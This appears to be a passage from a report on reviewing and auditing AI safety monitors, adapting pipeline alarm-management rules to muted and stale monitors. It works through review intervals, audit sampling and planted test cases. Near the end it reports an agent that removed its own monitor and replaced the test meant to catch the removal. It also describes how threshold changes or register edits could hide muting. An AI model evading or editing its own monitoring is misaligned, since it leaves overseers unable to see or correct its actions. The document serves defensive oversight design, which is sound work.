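A monthly review of stale counts, shelved time and muted share measures the condition of the fleet, while an audit checks whether people followed the procedures and kept the register accurate. A fleet can do well on one and badly on the other. It might have only three stale alarms because engineers have been raising thresholds without approval, or it might have every mute documented while a fifth of its coverage is muted.

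The people who run the monitors can review the numbers every month. The audit can be yearly, but someone else should do it. The auditor might draw 20 changes at random from the systems' change history and ask for the approval and reason for each, and for proof that any temporary change has ended. If all 20 are in order, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of changes broke the rules. The sample must not come from the file of approved changes, because unapproved changes would not appear there.

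An audit should also test some items that earlier reviews closed. If reviewers recorded in March that a monitor was working again, auditors can plant a test case in September to check whether it still works.

### A monthly review, step by step

Reviewers need the current lists of stale alarms and mutes, the results of the seeded tests, the coverage grid, and the unfinished items from the previous review. They can then work in this order.

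1. Check that the lists are complete. If the register has 200 monitors and the export has 180, the reviewers need to find the other 20 before they discuss anything else. They should also compare the number of seeded tests sent with the number due.
2. Find the cells of the grid in which no monitor is working. A two-day-old mute that leaves training runs unwatched is more urgent than a year-old one with a good backup.
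3. Establish whether the reason for each mute still applies, using evidence other than the owner's word. If the reason was a load test, the job scheduler will show whether the test is still running.
4. Decide whether anyone needs to sample the suppressed alerts or replay the monitor on stored transcripts.
5. Choose what to do about each item, and give it one owner and a date.
6. Look for causes that several items share, such as one noisy experiment or an expired credential.

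In the fifth step, reviewers can restore the monitor's earlier settings, repair a fault, redesign the monitor, retire it, or extend the mute to a new date. The five suppressions in the earlier comparison of live settings with the register might lead to these decisions.

| Monitor | Decision | Proof of closure |
|---|---|---|
| A, out of service for 210 days | Retire it, because a newer monitor covers the same activity | The newer monitor catches the planted cases that A used to catch, and the register no longer lists A |
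| B, threshold at 99 instead of 80 | Restore the threshold, because the load test has ended | A planted case that scores 85 raises an alarm |
| C, skips one job type | Redesign it to recognize the known false alarms, then remove the exclusion | A replay on that job type catches known incidents without too many false alarms |
| D, no recipient | Repair the route by assigning a response team | A planted alarm reaches someone on that team |
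| E, one check off during a trial | Extend the mute by three weeks | None yet, so the item stays open |

A ticket marked "done" shows only that somebody believed the work was finished. PHMSA similarly doesn't consider a field instrument's calibration complete until someone has verified the alarm's setting and description.

Extensions deserve the most suspicion because they let a review take place on schedule without changing anything. Suppose reviewers meet every 30 days and extend each mute by another 30 days with a fixed probability *p*. A mute waits 15 days on average for its first review and then receives an average of *p* / (1 − *p*) extensions. If reviewers extend half of the mutes, the average mute lasts 15 + 30 = 45 days. If they extend 80%, it lasts 15 + 120 = 135 days. Meeting twice as often would bring the first review forward by only about a week, so a developer with a high extension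 rate should lower that rate first, for example by requiring a more senior manager to approve any second extension.

### How often to review

A mute that someone sets at a random time and forgets goes unnoticed for, on average, half the interval between reviews. The table assumes that people forget six mutes a month, that each takes three days to fix once found, and that every review takes six hours of staff time. By Little's law, the average number of forgotten mutes in place at any time is the rate at which people forget them, 0.2 a day, multiplied by their average duration, which is half the review interval plus three days.

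| Interval | Average wait for a review | Average number of forgotten mutes | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 9.6 | 24 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 3.6 | 72 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 1.3 | 312 |

Reviewing monthly instead of quarterly takes 48 more hours a year and removes six forgotten mutes on average. Reviewing weekly instead of monthly takes another 240 hours and removes only 2.3 more.

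The best interval depends on how much a day of muting matters. Let *F* be the hours each review takes, *r* the number of forgotten mutes per day, and *c* the number of staff hours the developer would give up to prevent one monitor from being muted for one day. The total cost per day at an interval of *T* days is *F*/*T* for the reviews plus *rcT*/2 for the muting. It is lowest when

*T* = √(2*F* / *rc*)

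With *F* = 6 and *r* = 0.2, a 30-day interval is best if *c* is about 4 minutes. A developer that reviews monthly is acting as though a monitor-day of muting were as bad as losing about 4 minutes of somebody's time. For a weekly review, the figure is about 73 minutes. The formula gives some support to the regulator's argument about slow change, because a fleet with a quarter as many forgotten mutes can wait twice as long between reviews.

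Uneven timing wastes much of the benefit of regular reviews. If a developer repeatedly used the calendar-month loophole, alternating gaps of 60 days and 1 day, it would hold as many reviews as before. But the average wait between a mute and the next review would be (60² + 1²) / (2 × 61), or about 30 days, because most mutes would begin during the long gaps. A rule of "every month, and never more than 35 days apart" prevents this.

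Review meetings can't reasonably be held often enough to catch the most dangerous behaviour in time. In OpenAI's replay of its July incident, the alert came about 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. A monthly review has about a 4% chance of falling within any given 30-hour period, and a weekly one about 18%. High-harm monitors therefore need automatic triggers. Software could page a second person when a monitor for sandbox escapes has been muted for 30 minutes, or immediately when the last working monitor in a cell goes quiet. Triggers can also fail silently, so reviewers should test at least one each month as part of the monthly review.

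### Whether reviews reduce muting

The evidence that reviews reduce stale or suppressed alarms is thin. Alarms fell at the Energy Institute's petrochemical plant and on the cruise ship in the Lloyd's Register study, but each result compares one site before and after the work, without a similar site as a control. The work in both cases was repair and redesign, so the results show that fixing alarms helps, but not that regular meetings lead people to fix them.

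The study of Python projects indirectly supports regular reviews, because programmers often removed suppressions only while making a larger change. Scheduled reviews would probably remove more of them, but the researchers did not test this.

PHMSA expected its rules to produce net benefits of about $6 million over ten years. Because this is a forecast for the rules as a whole, including fatigue and training, it is not evidence about the monthly list in particular.

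Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because managers tend to start reviews in the teams with the highest counts. Suppose every team's count of stale alarms varies by chance around an average of 2.4, following a Poisson distribution. If a developer takes a snapshot and starts reviews in the teams with 5 or more stale alarms, those teams will average about 5.5 at the start. Some weeks later they will average 2.4, a fall of more than half, even if the reviews have no effect.

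Pipeline operators' records may already contain better data. *Control Room Management Outline* (Herrin, 2025) reports 199 pipeline operators with control rooms in Texas, where Herrin's employer, the Railroad Commission, regulates pipelines. Some small gas systems are exempt from the alarm rules, but the other operators must keep records showing that they comply. A regulator could use those records to measure how long alarms stayed inhibited and whether companies with prompt reviews did better.

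An AI developer could run a fairer test itself. With 20 teams, it could start reviews in ten chosen at random and add the other ten three months later. If teams would average 2.4 stale alarms each without reviews, a single snapshot would barely be enough to detect a halving, so the developer should take one every week. It should compare the two groups' muted hours as well as their numbers of stale alarms.

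### What AI developers have promised

OpenAI's plan to demand a monitoring safety case for each category of workload, and to stop automatically any workload that falls short, goes further than a periodic review. How well this would deal with suppressed alarms depends largely on whether a workload with a muted monitor counts as falling short.

A safety case describes the monitoring in place when it was written. If an engineer later mutes the only monitor that watches for sandbox escapes, the argument no longer holds, even though the document hasn't changed. The case should therefore include conditions that software can check continuously, for example, that every cell has a working monitor and that each monitor has passed a seeded test within the past day.

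If OpenAI stopped a workload 30 minutes after its last monitor went quiet, and the software detected every mute, no mute could leave the workload running unwatched for more than 30 minutes. With monthly reviews, a forgotten mute lasts 15 days on average before anyone finds it. But automatic stops would also allow a short fault in a shared paging service to stop many workloads at once. To avoid a stop, engineers might raise a monitor's threshold instead of muting it openly, because the monitor would still appear to be working. Planted cases that score just above the approved threshold would reveal the change.

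No AI developer appears to publish how many of its alarms are stale or shelved. The laws and codes that require reviews cover broader safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to review their published frameworks at least once a year. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to assess at least every 12 months whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. Both duties resemble the yearly review of a pipeline company's alarm plan. Neither text, as published, has an equivalent of the monthly list, so a company could complete its yearly review without counting its muted monitors.

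### Who should do the reviewing

The engineer who muted a monitor usually knows the most about it and should explain the mute to the reviewers, but should not decide whether to extend it. Responders benefit from fewer alarms, and the team running an experiment benefits from not being interrupted. The review's chair should come from a group that has neither interest and whose pay does not depend on low alarm counts or on launching models quickly.

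PHMSA originally wanted a senior executive to certify every year that the company had complied with the rules. Industry groups objected that lower-level managers should do this work and that PHMSA had shown no safety benefit. PHMSA agreed that lower-level staff would probably do the checking, and dropped the requirement. Companies must instead show their procedures to inspectors on request. An executive's signature would have added little information, but it would have given one powerful person a reason to ask about the list. A developer could get some of that benefit by sending a named executive the longest-running mutes and the dates when reviewers extended them.

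Outside reviewers are less exposed to internal pressure. METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, which suggests that outsiders can find problems a company has missed or left unfixed. However, nobody has compared outside reviewers with an internal team given the same time and access.

A developer can also test its reviewers. An auditor could create ten duplicate monitors, register them as if they were real, and give each an expired mute, without affecting real coverage. If the reviewers find 7 of the 10 planted mutes and 21 real ones, they are probably finding about 70% of expired mutes. That would mean there are about 30 real ones, with about 9 still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the planted mutes are as hard to find as the real ones. Rewarding reviewers for the share of planted mutes they find is safer than rewarding a low count of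 expired mutes, because hiding a mute would not improve their score.

Agents that can edit monitor settings threaten the review itself. In one case OpenAI disclosed in October, an agent removed its own monitor and replaced the test that should have detected the removal. If an agent can also edit the register or the export, reviewers will receive a list that shows no problems. The export should come from a separate account that no agent can use and go straight to storage where nobody can alter past copies.

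AI models can still do much of the routine work, such as matching entries and drafting the list. A person should choose the random samples and confirm that planted alarms arrive. If an agent's account changes a monitor, a person should be told that day rather than at the monthly meeting. Reviewers should also check which accounts can make such changes, because a permission granted for a single software migration can last long after it ends.
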